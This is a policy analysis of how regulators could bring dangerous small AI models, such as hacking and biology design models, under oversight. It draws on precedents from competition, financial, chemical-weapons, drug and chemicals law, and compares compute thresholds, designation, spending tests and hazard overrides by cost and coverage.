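The Commission's evidence was mostly about how many users iPadOS had and how easily they could leave. iPadOS had 11 times the threshold number of business users, and its number of consumers was just below the threshold and likely to rise. The Commission found that consumers were reluctant to switch because of their other Apple products, and that businesses such as games developers could not easily do without iPad users.

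This case was about as favourable to discretion as any could be. Apple was a known company, it already had to comply for a nearly identical product, and it held detailed records of its users. The closest equivalent in AI would be a distilled model from a developer whose larger model is already covered. The regulator would know the developer and could use the larger model's test results as a guide. It would have none of these advantages with a protein model on a university website.

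The Commission also won in court under the same law. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, met the thresholds for users and size but argued that it should not count as a gatekeeper. It sued in November 2023, and the General Court dismissed the case in July 2024 under a faster procedure than usual. The designation stayed in force in the meantime. However, the case is more useful for understanding how companies can contest a presumption than how regulators can designate companies below a threshold, because the law presumed that ByteDance was covered and ByteDance had to show otherwise.

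### MetLife

The American example went much worse for the regulator. After the financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of financial regulators led by the Treasury Secretary. The Council may place a company that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision if its distress could threaten the country's financial stability.

Like Annex XIII, the statute lists factors to consider but doesn't give them weights. To make its decisions more predictable, the Council published guidance in 2012 describing a three-stage process. The Council would first look for companies with at least $50 billion in assets that also crossed one of five other numerical thresholds, such as $20 billion in debt. It would then study public information about those companies, and finally ask the most worrying ones for confidential information.

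MetLife, the country's largest life insurer, reached the final stage in July 2013. The Council proposed to designate it in September 2014, held a hearing that November and made its final decision in December, 17 months after the final stage began. The Council's insurance expert voted against the decision.

MetLife sued in January 2015 and won in March 2016. Judge Rosemary Collyer found that the Council had departed from its guidance without admitting it. The Council had promised in the guidance to consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but it assumed that MetLife was in distress and asked what would follow. She also found that the Council had failed to estimate the resulting losses and had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal in January 2018 under a new administration.

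The Treasury Secretary, Jacob Lew, objected that the court had imposed requirements Congress never enacted. The Council had a substantial argument for its approach. Regulators are bad at predicting which company will fail, and a law meant to prevent financial crises would be of little use if it applied only once failure was likely. A regulator deciding about a dangerous AI model has the same problem. It can test whether the model would help someone make a pathogen, but it has no good way to estimate the chance that someone will use it to do so.

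Part of the Council's trouble came from trying to be predictable. Guidance helps companies anticipate a regulator's decisions, but they can also go to court to hold the regulator to it. If the Commission published weights for the Annex XIII criteria, developers could predict designation more easily, and they could challenge any decision that departed from the weights. The Commission could protect itself by writing looser guidance, but developers would learn less from it.

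The MetLife judgment does not bind European courts, which usually defer to the Commission on complicated technical assessments unless it made a clear error. But they do check whether the Commission gave adequate reasons, got its facts right and followed its own published guidance, so they could still overturn an AI designation based on one ambiguous test.

### What discretion costs

A regulator with discretion can respond to a danger that nobody foresaw when the law was written. It could designate a distilled general-purpose model that matches its teacher, or one that becomes dangerous only when someone gives it the right tools, without first deciding how every such model should count towards a threshold. It can also release models that a fixed rule would keep covering. The American Council used similar discretion with GE Capital, the financial arm of General Electric, which it had designated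 in 2013. It ended the designation in 2016, after the company had sold or closed enough of its business to cut its assets by more than half.

An AI developer that controls access to its model could similarly remove the dangerous ability or add safeguards, then ask the regulator to reassess it. If the developer has published the model's parameters, it can improve only the next version.

Delay reduces the benefit of designation even when the regulator eventually decides correctly. Suppose a company hosts a model for two years and the risk is spread evenly over that time. If the regulator takes eight months, as with iPadOS, a third of the risk has passed before any duty applies. If it takes 17 months, as with MetLife, about 70% has passed. While the regulator deliberates, the same ability also spreads to models that need less compute. If the compute needed for it falls by two-thirds each year,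 a developer would need about half as much after eight months and a fifth as much after 17.

The Act may not let a regulator designate small models before release, when designation could still prevent copying. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 111 also says that people may understand a model's capabilities better after its release. Designation will therefore probably come after release in most cases.

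Unpredictability hurts small developers most. Article 52 has no procedure for a developer to ask, before releasing a model, whether the Commission would designate it. A large company can hire lawyers to make an informed guess and prepare to comply in case its model is designated. A start-up might drop a harmless product, or might do nothing because it has never heard of the Commission's power to designate models.

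Case-by-case decisions can also treat similar developers differently. Suppose two companies release models with the same dangerous ability, but one publishes thorough test results and the other publishes nothing. The panel can base an alert on the published results, so the company that released them is more likely to face new duties. If developers notice this, they will publish less, and the panel will find it harder to identify dangerous models. A legal duty to report test results would weaken this incentive, but someone would have to decide which small developers it covered.

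A regulator may also come to favour the industry it oversees, which economists call capture. This can happen without corruption, because officials rely on developers for information, may hope to work for them later, and hear from them far more often than from the people a model might harm. The European Commission also has competing aims. It says it is committed to "innovation friendly" implementation of the Act, and some national governments want lighter rules for their own companies. A decision to designate a promising European start-up could be unpopular in Brussels even if the evidence supported it.

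Capture can affect rules too, since companies can lobby for a higher threshold. But raising a threshold is public and applies to everyone, while a decision not to designate a model may leave no record. The scientific panel is a partial safeguard because its members can raise an alert without the Commission's permission. Article 90 requires the panel to give reasons for an alert, but it does not require the Commission to explain a decision not to act on one. If the Commission had to publish each alert and any such explanation, outsiders could judge whether it was being too lenient.

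### When is supervision justified?

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, has published a defence of discretion that takes these dangers seriously. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* describes supervision as an arrangement in which officials have both powers to gather information and significant freedom to decide what to do with it. It accepts that supervisors can wield real power with limited accountability, and would use supervision only if three conditions hold:

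- No other kind of regulation can achieve the aim.
- The aim is important enough to outweigh the risks of giving officials discretion.
- Supervision could actually achieve it.

The article argues for supervising frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These companies are few and easy to find, and they keep releasing new models. Supervisors can get to know each company over several years, and what they learn about one model helps them assess the next. Written rules may go out of date between releases.

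The argument for discretion is weaker for small models, even where the possible harm is just as great. A legislature might be able to describe some dangerous biological tools by what they do, as RAND did in its ratings, in which case discretion would not be the only option. Supervision would also be harder, because officials cannot build a long relationship with a developer they have never heard of, or with a student who publishes one model and moves on.

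Supervision could still work for a small number of specialised developers that regularly release advanced tools. The 57 leading biological tools that RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed would be a manageable start, and some developers probably made more than one of them. With the capacity assumed above, a unit the size of the AI Office's could evaluate all 57 in a little under two and a half years if it did nothing else. It would need biologists as well as language model experts, and for most of these tools it would first need a law allowing it to regulate them.

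## How do laws on chemicals and drugs catch what their lists miss?

A list of dangerous biological tools would become incomplete as soon as someone released a new one. Governments have had the same problem with chemicals and drugs for decades, so they list the dangers they know about and add a broader criterion to cover the rest. In the Chemical Weapons Convention, this criterion is the purpose for which someone holds a chemical. American drug law uses similarity to a listed drug, and European chemicals law uses the hazardous properties of the substance.

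### A ban based on purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. Article II defines any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, farming or research, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. This rule is called the general purpose criterion. It allows a water company to keep tonnes of chlorine but makes chlorine in an artillery shell a chemical weapon.

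The treaty also has three schedules, which list chemicals by name or family. As OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains, a chemical intended as a weapon counts as one whether or not the schedules include it. The schedules mainly determine what governments must report about peaceful activity and what inspectors routinely check. Under Article VI of the treaty, *Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention*, governments must ensure that people use toxic chemicals of every kind only for permitted purposes, but routine declarations and inspections apply to the listed chemicals and certain other facilities. A government that owns a chemical weapon must declare and destroy it even if the chemical is unlisted.

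More dangerous chemicals trigger routine duties at smaller quantities. Schedule 1 lists the most dangerous ones, and a country may produce no more than one tonne of them a year, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*. The UK government's guide to annual declarations for Schedule 2, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), gives three thresholds. Its guide for Schedule 3, also called *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), gives a much higher one. Even some unlisted chemicals must be reported if a plant makes enough of them, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

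| Chemicals | Quantity in a year | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | More than 100 grams, for research or medicine | Production only at a facility with government approval |
| Schedule 2 | More than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | The site must make a declaration |
| Schedule 3 | More than 30 tonnes | The site must make a declaration, and inspectors may visit if it makes more than 200 tonnes |
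| Unlisted organic chemicals | More than 200 tonnes | The government must declare the site |

A single quantity threshold for every chemical would have worked badly, because a threshold of 1 kg would have covered most of the chemical industry, while one of 200 tonnes would have missed enough nerve agent for a war.

### Novichok

In March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, notes that allegations about these agents had been in the open literature for years, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of chemicals had not changed since 1997.

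The attack was illegal despite the gap in the schedules, because the general purpose criterion covered it. Britain could still tell the OPCW's council, within days, that Russia had failed for years to declare a chemical weapons programme. Russia rejected the accusation.

Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1. Russia objected at first but changed its position after other states accepted additions it had proposed, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. Member states adopted both sets of changes by consensus in November 2019. OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) explains that such changes bind every member 180 days after formal notice, without ratification. Even with this procedure, the new entries took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months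 after the attack in Salisbury.

Routine oversight of the new chemicals began on that date. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) required governments to report any transfer of them between countries from then on. If a facility already working with them had never been declared, its government had until 2 October to declare it, and inspectors would visit as soon as possible afterwards. The first report on past activities covered only the period since 7 June. For the previous 23 years, peaceful work on these chemicals had not been subject to the Schedule 1 reporting rules, although Schedule 2 already covered some of the chemicals.

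On 20 August 2020, less than 11 weeks after the extended list took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW (2020) found that the agent resembled chemicals in two of the new entries but was not on the list. Kelle concludes that "no list, no matter how long and sophisticated, will ever be complete".

The criterion covered this attack too, but it could not show who was responsible. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other states formally asked Russia to clarify what had happened. Kelle reports that Russia's reply did not address their questions, and that 55 states repeated the request the next month. The states could have demanded a challenge inspection, the treaty's strongest means of checking compliance, but had not done so when Kelle wrote. A broad criterion makes it hard to escape the law by using a new chemical, but it does not supply the evidence that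 regular declarations and inspections might have produced.

### Drugs that resemble listed drugs

The US Controlled Substances Act lists drugs in five schedules, and Congress or the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can add a drug to them. Sellers could once avoid the schedules by slightly altering a listed drug. Congress responded with the Analogue Act of 1986, which treats certain unlisted substances as Schedule I drugs, the most restricted kind, if the seller intends people to consume them.

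Prosecutors have generally had to prove that a substance's chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. They have generally also had to prove that its effect on the nervous system is similar to or greater than that of such a drug, or that the seller claimed or intended it to be. This test is a standard because a jury decides after the sale whether the substance was similar enough.

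The Justice Department finds cases about unlisted drugs harder to prosecute than cases about listed ones because they raise complicated scientific questions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), which advises Congress. Some synthetic drugs may escape the law altogether because their effects are unpredictable or combine the effects of several kinds of drug. A brief on the website of the NACDL, an association of American defence lawyers, argued that federal appeals courts used markedly different tests of whether drugs have similar chemical structures, and that scientists had no agreed way to measure that similarity.

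Precedent does little to turn this standard into a rule over time, because whether one drug resembles another is a question of fact for each jury. Prosecutors may have to prove the resemblance again when they charge the next person who sells the same drug.

Sellers also complain that they had no fair warning. In *United States v. Klecker* (2002, Justia), a man charged with distributing two unlisted drugs argued that the Act's definition of an analogue was too vague and that nobody had announced that these drugs were analogues. The appeals court upheld the Act the following year. A published list would have answered the second complaint, but the Act was meant to supplement a list.

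### What must the seller know?

The Supreme Court considered a related problem in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). According to the opinion on FindLaw, Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine, to a video store in Virginia. Some labels said "not for human consumption", and others said the product contained no analogues of certain listed drugs. McFadden argued at trial that he did not know the law covered what he was selling. The judge told the jury it could convict him if he knowingly distributed a substance with effects similar to those of a controlled drug and intended people to consume it. The jury convicted him.

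The Supreme Court ruled that this instruction was incomplete and sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the mistake had made any difference. Prosecutors must show that the seller knew the substance was controlled. They can prove either that the seller knew it was illegal under the drug laws, even if the seller didn't know which drug it was, or that the seller knew the features that make it an analogue, even if the seller had never heard of the Analogue Act. The Court added that requiring knowledge makes a law less vague and limits prosecutors' discretion.

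Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but doubted the second route. He gave the example of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone. Only hydrocodone is a controlled substance, but someone could know exactly which of the two they had without knowing whether it was controlled. The knowledge requirement protects people who make an honest mistake, but it also gives prosecutors one more thing to prove.

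### A rule for a whole class

Fentanyl, a powerful opioid, has so many possible variants that the government stopped relying on case-by-case proof for them. In February 2018 the DEA issued a temporary order that placed a class of "fentanyl-related substances", defined by particular changes to fentanyl's structure, in Schedule I. Congress extended the order several times and made it permanent in July 2025 with the HALT Fentanyl Act. The Analogue Act still applies to other drugs.

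Prosecutors now need to show only that a substance fits the definition, instead of proving that it resembles fentanyl closely enough and has a similar effect. The government may publish a list of substances in the class, but under the U.S. *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), a substance's absence from this list "does not negate the control status of the substance". The definition is a rule in Kaplow's sense, because its content is settled before anyone sells the drug, although a seller may need a chemist to apply it.

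Congress could write this rule without finding out whether each substance was dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) reports that the class of fentanyl-related substances contains thousands of chemicals, many with unknown effects. This lack of evidence apparently prevented the DEA from permanently controlling the whole class through its usual procedure. Critics say the definition is overinclusive because it may cover inactive substances. They also say it is underinclusive because it misses opioids unrelated to fentanyl and fentanyl variants with chemical changes the definition doesn't mention.

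The first error is serious because some offences carry mandatory minimum prison sentences. Several other bills would have created a quick way to lift controls on substances that turned out to be harmless, but the HALT Act did not, so the DEA has to use its ordinary procedure or Congress has to pass another law. The Act does make research easier. For example, scientists who already have permission to study Schedule I drugs can continue their work on a newly listed one if they apply within 90 days. Their results could show which substances do not belong in the class.

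A 2019 bill would have defined the class by effect instead, covering every drug that acts on the same receptor in the body as morphine. This would have included dangerous opioids with quite different structures, but someone would have had to establish how each drug acts. The choice between defining drugs by structure and by effect resembles the one between compute thresholds and capability evaluations.

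It is hard to tell how much the class-wide rule has achieved. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* gives sentencing figures for only two years, covering three cases involving these substances, with several others still pending. The number may be low because the rule deterred people from making new variants, or because prosecutors had little use for it.

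### Tonnage and hazard under REACH

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, is the closest parallel to a size threshold with a hazard override. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must generally register it with the European Chemicals Agency and provide data on its properties, with more data required at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Tonnage is a crude guide to how many people might come into contact with a substance, and a company that sells more of it can usually better afford the tests.

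Authorisation, a separate and stricter part of the law, has no minimum tonnage. It applies to "substances of very high concern", such as those that cause cancer, damage fertility, or persist and build up in living things. Officials can also add a substance case by case if it gives rise to an equivalent level of concern. The process has four main steps:

1. A national government, or the agency at the European Commission's request, presents evidence that a substance qualifies.
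2. If the national governments' representatives agree, the agency places it on a list of candidates. Certain duties to inform customers begin immediately.
3. The Commission may then move it to the authorisation list and set a date after which companies need permission to use it.
4. A company that wants permission must show that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

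A company that imports 900 kg a year of a solvent on the authorisation list needs permission to use it but does not have to register it. A company that imports 900 tonnes a year of a mild solvent that is not on the list must register it and supply extensive data, but does not need permission to use it.

REACH also set earlier registration deadlines for some hazardous substances. Companies generally had until 2018 to register existing substances they made in quantities of 1 to 100 tonnes a year. For substances already known to cause cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm, the deadline was 2010, the same as for substances above 1,000 tonnes.

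The override has no minimum tonnage, but it is weaker in practice than that suggests. By law, officials must normally give priority to candidates that persist in the environment, have widespread uses or sell in high volumes when they decide which to move to the authorisation list. A dangerous substance with a few specialised users may therefore stay off the list for a long time. Scientific research that uses less than a tonne a year under controlled conditions is also exempt from authorisation.

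Officials may also lack the evidence to act. Nobody has to register a substance below one tonne, so its dangers may be unknown. A separate EU law requires companies to classify and label hazardous chemicals they sell in any quantity, but they can mostly rely on existing information about health effects. If nobody has tested a substance, its label may not warn of its dangers.

### What carries over to AI models?

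The Analogue Act treats an unlisted analogue as a Schedule I drug, but the Convention and REACH show that the broad trigger need not carry the same duties as the precise one. Under the Convention, a chemical missing from the schedules may escape routine inspection, but nobody may use it as a weapon. REACH requires data on chemicals above a certain tonnage and permission to use chemicals with certain hazards. The EU's AI Act instead gives a designated small model the same duties as a model above the compute threshold, and designation depends on whether the small model is equivalent to the most advanced ones. REACH does not require a rare carcinogen to be equivalent to a common solvent, and a similar override for AI could depend on a model's own hazards.

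The Convention's purpose test would be less useful for AI. It would cover a person who trained a model to design a poison for murder. But most developers of hazardous models have a lawful purpose, and the danger comes from what someone else might do with the model. The test would not cover a university that published a drug-discovery model, even if the model were very good at designing toxins.

Similarity is also harder to define for models than for drugs. A drug's structure gives chemists some indication of what it does, but two models with the same architecture and number of parameters can do completely different things because their developers trained them on different data. A model distilled from one many times its size can also have much the same abilities. A law on "substantially similar" models would therefore have to compare abilities, which brings back the problems of choosing a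 test and a pass mark. If the law also required proof of knowledge, as in *McFadden*, developers would have a reason not to test their models unless the law made them.

The largest difference between chemicals and AI models is that a chemical's properties are fixed. The harm it does depends on the dose and on how people use it, but once scientists have measured its toxicity, the result holds for every later batch. Altering the molecule makes a different chemical, which officials can assess separately. A model's abilities can change after the assessment, when someone fine-tunes it, connects it to new tools or lets it run for longer. A regulator that listed one of Meta's Llama models as harmless would not know whether the tens of thousands of modified versions were harmless too.

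Quantity limits the harm a chemical can do, since 900 kg can reach only a limited number of people and making more requires more raw materials. In this respect, tonnage is more like a model's number of users than its training compute. Someone who downloads a small model can copy it a million times without increasing its training compute.

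## Which combination of triggers would catch a dangerous small model?

Lawmakers can combine triggers so that one catches some of the models another misses. Researchers have proposed several combinations, mostly with large general-purpose models in mind, and the combinations differ greatly in how they would apply to a small model.

### Compute first, restrictions later

In the most common design, a compute threshold decides which models developers must test, and the law restricts only those that turn out to be dangerous. Heim and Koessler support this approach, and Transformer made a detailed case for it in the month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Its main argument is the cost of testing every new model, which would burden start-ups most. It also proposed raising the threshold whenever a new generation of models proved harmless, so that only a few of the largest developers would ever have to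 comply.

A small model never enters this filter, so nobody has to test it, however dangerous it is. Transformer concedes that universal testing might catch some dangerous models that the filter misses, but does not think this would justify thousands of evaluations of obviously harmless models. Its argument is about where a new danger will first appear. It deliberately does not address how to control a dangerous ability once better methods allow small models to have it. A rising threshold would make that problem worse.

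Some versions of SB 1047 tried to close the gap by also covering models with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold. Transformer calls this kind of clause "a bit of a fudge" but thinks it acceptable in a fast-moving industry. The clause might cover a distilled chatbot if its developer tested it and admitted the similarity, but it would not cover a biology model, which has nothing like the general abilities of a large language model.

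### A lower figure for biology

A legislature can keep the compute filter and lower the threshold for risky domains. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 did this for models trained mainly on biological sequences, setting their threshold at 10²³ operations.

Very few models crossed the threshold. Epoch AI identified one, xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein language model with 100 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 768 A100 chips between January and June 2023, using about 6 × 10²³ operations. Heim still knew of only one model above the threshold in April 2024. But xTrimoPGLM-100B came from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap, and the order applied its reporting duties to American companies.

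At least two American models passed the figure later. EvolutionaryScale used about 10²⁴ FLOP to train the largest version of ESM3, which it announced in June 2024. Evo 2 appeared in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. Its training took 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*.

The threshold placed almost no burden on harmless models, but it missed most biological models. In early 2024, more than a dozen were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Universities and companies had trained several of the best-known ones, such as ESM2-15B, with roughly 10²² FLOP. Lowering the threshold to 10²² would have covered these too, but it would have raised the same question about models at 10²¹.

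It was also hard to forecast how many models a given threshold would cover. Epoch AI first estimated that training compute for biological models was growing eight- to tenfold a year, which would have put most of that dozen above the threshold within about a year. After expanding the database to more than 360 models, Villalobos and Atanasov reported in *Announcing Expanded Biology AI Coverage* that growth was rapid from 2017 to 2021 and then slowed markedly.

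The word "primarily" in the order left another gap. Galactica-120B, a language model for science, took more than 10²³ operations and learned partly from protein databases, but most of its training data was text, so the lower threshold probably did not apply to it. Epoch AI counted about seven billion known protein sequences. At an assumed 300 tokens each, that is about two trillion tokens, a fifth of the ten trillion or so that developers typically use to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer could therefore have trained such a model on every known protein without triggering either threshold. A law could close this gap by measuring the amount of biological data instead of its share of the training data.

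A lower figure aimed at hacking would be even harder to design. Almost every general-purpose language model learns from computer code, so a low figure for any model trained on code would cover nearly all of them. A low figure only for models trained mainly on code would miss a general model that is good at hacking.

### What replaced the biological figure?

No American rule has replaced it. The federal government has instead regulated what people do with biological designs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a White House policy of July 2026 applies when researchers plan to create a more dangerous pathogen from a computer-generated design. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including developing models that can design new biological agents, unless an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern,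 is involved. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy also sets up a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology.

A second policy, issued on 5 November 2026, requires anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence. The Congressional Research Service notes that the duties fall on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on AI model developers. Controls at this stage have an advantage because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone until somebody makes it. But the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which will write the screening standards, has warned that current screening tools might not detect some AI-designed sequences.

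Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that California's SB 53 covers only models "designed for generality of output", so it would not catch a specialised biology model, even one above 10²⁶ FLOP. The European duties to assess biological risk, which GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes, also apply only to general-purpose models.

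### Rules for large developers

Regulating companies instead of models is another way to avoid the weaknesses of a compute threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers sample wording for a law that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

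Officials would not have to count FLOP, which is becoming harder to do. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether the total should include the compute used to generate training data, or to repeat part of a run that failed. If a model keeps learning after release, it is unclear when training ends. Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion, but banking and employment law already have ways to treat related companies as one. The few frontier developers would also find this hard to hide.

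This design covers some small models that a compute threshold misses, because the duties extend to everything a large developer does. Ball and Ramakrishnan think OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below SB 1047's compute threshold, but a law based on spending would have covered it along with OpenAI's other models. The design could also cover models that are dangerous in combination. For example, a company might have a highly capable agent that knows nothing about making biological weapons and a much weaker model trained on unpublished data about them. Testing either model alone might reveal little danger, but a regulator that supervised the whole company could ask what the two can do together.

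But it misses small laboratories. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP cost about $700,000 and one of 10²² FLOP about $7,000. A start-up could do the larger run 1,000 times and still spend less than $1 billion on compute. Even a drug company that spent several billion dollars on protein models would probably not be covered, because the sample wording counts only research towards models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks.

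Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that they "do not have any very good answer" if models well behind the frontier become able to help people make biological weapons. They suggest that a second law could cover the developers of such models if there were few enough of them, but doubt that the number would stay small for long. Strict limits on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without international cooperation.

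SB 53 uses its developer-based condition, a $500 million revenue test, to reduce coverage. A developer that exceeds the compute threshold but has less revenue only has to publish a high-level transparency report, according to the California State Assembly. A law meant to reach more small models would cover developers that meet either condition.

### A hazard override at any size

A legislature could instead keep a size threshold and add a hazard override that covers any model with specified dangerous features, regardless of size. European chemicals law combines tonnage and hazard in this way. For AI, Brundage and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for specific areas of risk, which would have a similar effect.

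After workshops with researchers and companies, Toner and Fist described two ways to decide which models a law should cover in *Regulating the AI Frontier* (2023). The first sets a very high compute threshold and adds more models based on other criteria, such as results on tests of dangerous capabilities. The second covers a wide range of models and exempts developers who show they deserve it. American copyright law takes the second approach with online platforms, which can avoid liability if they remove infringing material when notified.

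If the law starts narrow, the regulator must find a dangerous small model and prove that it qualifies, whereas a law that starts broad requires the model's developer to come forward, along with thousands of developers of harmless models. Toner and Fist did not settle what to do about specialised models such as AlphaFold, although they thought advanced versions could pose serious risks.

An override could take a different form in each domain. For biology, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, describes a proposal to identify the riskiest design tools and require their developers to assess and reduce the risks. One possible safeguard is giving unrestricted access only to researchers with relevant expertise. The proposal selects tools by what they do, so it needs no compute threshold. It could cover few models, since the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security thinks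 only a very small number of biological models merit federal evaluation.

The US government has begun to build a capability trigger for hacking. An executive order of June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) tells agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cybersecurity capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", so a small model could in principle qualify. But the order relies on voluntary cooperation, and NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that it rules out using its testing framework to create a mandatory licence. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), by mid-October the government had still not published the framework or made clear which models it covers.

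An override can easily cover too much. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that the models that cause concern also speed up the design of vaccines, diagnostics and antitoxins, so indiscriminate restrictions would weaken defences against disease. It is also unclear how much an openly released model adds to what someone could already do with published sequences and search tools. A law could reduce this problem by listing particular functions and comparing each model with tools already available, but an override would still have no effect until somebody noticed the model.

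### Principles first, rules later

If nobody can yet write a good list of dangerous functions, a legislature might begin with a looser standard. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles and moving to rules later for safety duties at the largest developers. In the meantime, regulators and outside experts would watch those developers closely, and governments would urgently build the regulators' expertise.

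The recommendation depends on seven assumptions, several of which do not hold for small developers. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices and can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. That is plausible for a company with a safety department and a legal team, but a university group of five has neither and may not know that the law exists. Other assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and that regulators have limited expertise, fit small models at least as well as large ones. Regulators therefore know least about what to require of small developers, even though these developers most need clear instructions.

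Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be preferable where their assumptions fail. For small models, the law could give the regulator a broad aim and developers a short published list of functions that trigger regulation. A biology group would only have to check whether its model had a listed function. The regulator would investigate new kinds of tool and add to the list as it learned, so officials would deal with most of the uncertainty.

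This works only if somebody keeps the list current. According to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must examine recent evidence by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, and recommend whether to update the bill's definitions. The department can only advise, so its reviews may not change the law.

The review may also be too narrow to help with biology. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists three definitions that the department must assess: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The requirement that a model be general is in a fourth definition, "foundation model". The department could recommend a lower compute threshold every year and still not bring in any specialised models, unless it also proposed changing the kind of model the statute covers.

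### Three invented models

Three invented models show how the designs differ:

- A large company trains a **general model** with slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP.
- A start-up distils a **hacking model** with 10²⁴ FLOP. It is a general-purpose chatbot that is unusually good at breaking into computers, and anyone can download it.
- A university group trains a **biology model** with 10²² FLOP. It predicts which mutations would help a virus evade immunity, and the group plans to publish its parameters.

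Suppose these three models are the only dangerous ones among the 20 large general models, 1,000 small general models and 500 biology models that developers release each year. A full test costs $1 million and is always accurate. Full precautions cost $10 million per model. Small general models can also be given an automated screen that costs $5,000. As in the earlier example, it catches three in four dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Of the biology models, 50 have a function on a published list of concerns.

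Each entry in the table shows who would catch the model, when, and the yearly cost to harmless models of the same kind.

| Trigger | General model, 10²⁶ FLOP | Hacking model, 10²⁴ FLOP | Biology model, 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold of 10²⁶, with full precautions | Its developer, before training; $190 million | Missed | Missed |
| Full test of every model | Evaluators, before release; $19 million | Evaluators, before release; $999 million | Evaluators, before release, if a suitable test exists; $499 million |
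| Designation, as in the AI Act | Not needed, because the Act's compute presumption applies | The regulator, probably months after release, if someone alerts it; $4 million | Missed, because it is not general-purpose |
| Compute filter, then tests | Its developer before training, then evaluators before release; $19 million | Missed | Missed |
| Compute filter with a lower figure of 10²³ for biology | Same as the compute filter | Missed | Missed |
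| Developer spending above $1 billion | Its developer, from its budget, before training; $19 million | Missed, unless a large company made it | Missed |
| Compute filter with a hazard override | Same as the compute filter | The automated screen, before release, three times in four; $55 million | Its developer, from the published list, before release; $49 million |

The figure for designation assumes that the regulator examines five small general models a year, including the dangerous one. The figure for spending assumes that all 20 large models come from companies above the limit.

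Every design catches the large model, but neither a lower compute threshold for biology nor a spending threshold catches either small model. The compute filter costs a tenth as much as imposing full precautions on everyone above the threshold, which is the main reason to prefer it to a compute threshold alone.

Only universal testing and the hazard override can catch both small models before anyone can copy them. For harmless models, universal testing costs about $1.5 billion a year and the override about $123 million. The override is cheaper because it uses the list and the screen to decide which models need a full test, but it has a one-in-four chance of missing the hacking model.

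Whether it is worth $123 million depends on the hazard. In the earlier examples, finding a model that might enable a $500 million cyberattack prevented an expected loss of $25 million. Spending $55 million for a three-in-four chance of finding one such model would therefore lose money on average, and would break even only if about three models in every thousand were that dangerous. Finding a model with a 1% chance of helping to cause an epidemic prevented an expected loss of $440 million, about nine times the cost of the biological list. With these figures, an override is much easier to justify for biology than for hacking, although the case for hacking would be stronger if a model could help disable a country's power grid.

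The result also depends on how precise the list is. If it covered 400 of the 500 biology models instead of 50, testing the harmless ones under the override would cost $399 million, nearly as much as testing all 500. If the list omitted the function that made the university's model dangerous, the override would miss that model. Officials would have to accept some errors of both kinds, at least until they had studied more of these tools.

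### What would an override need?

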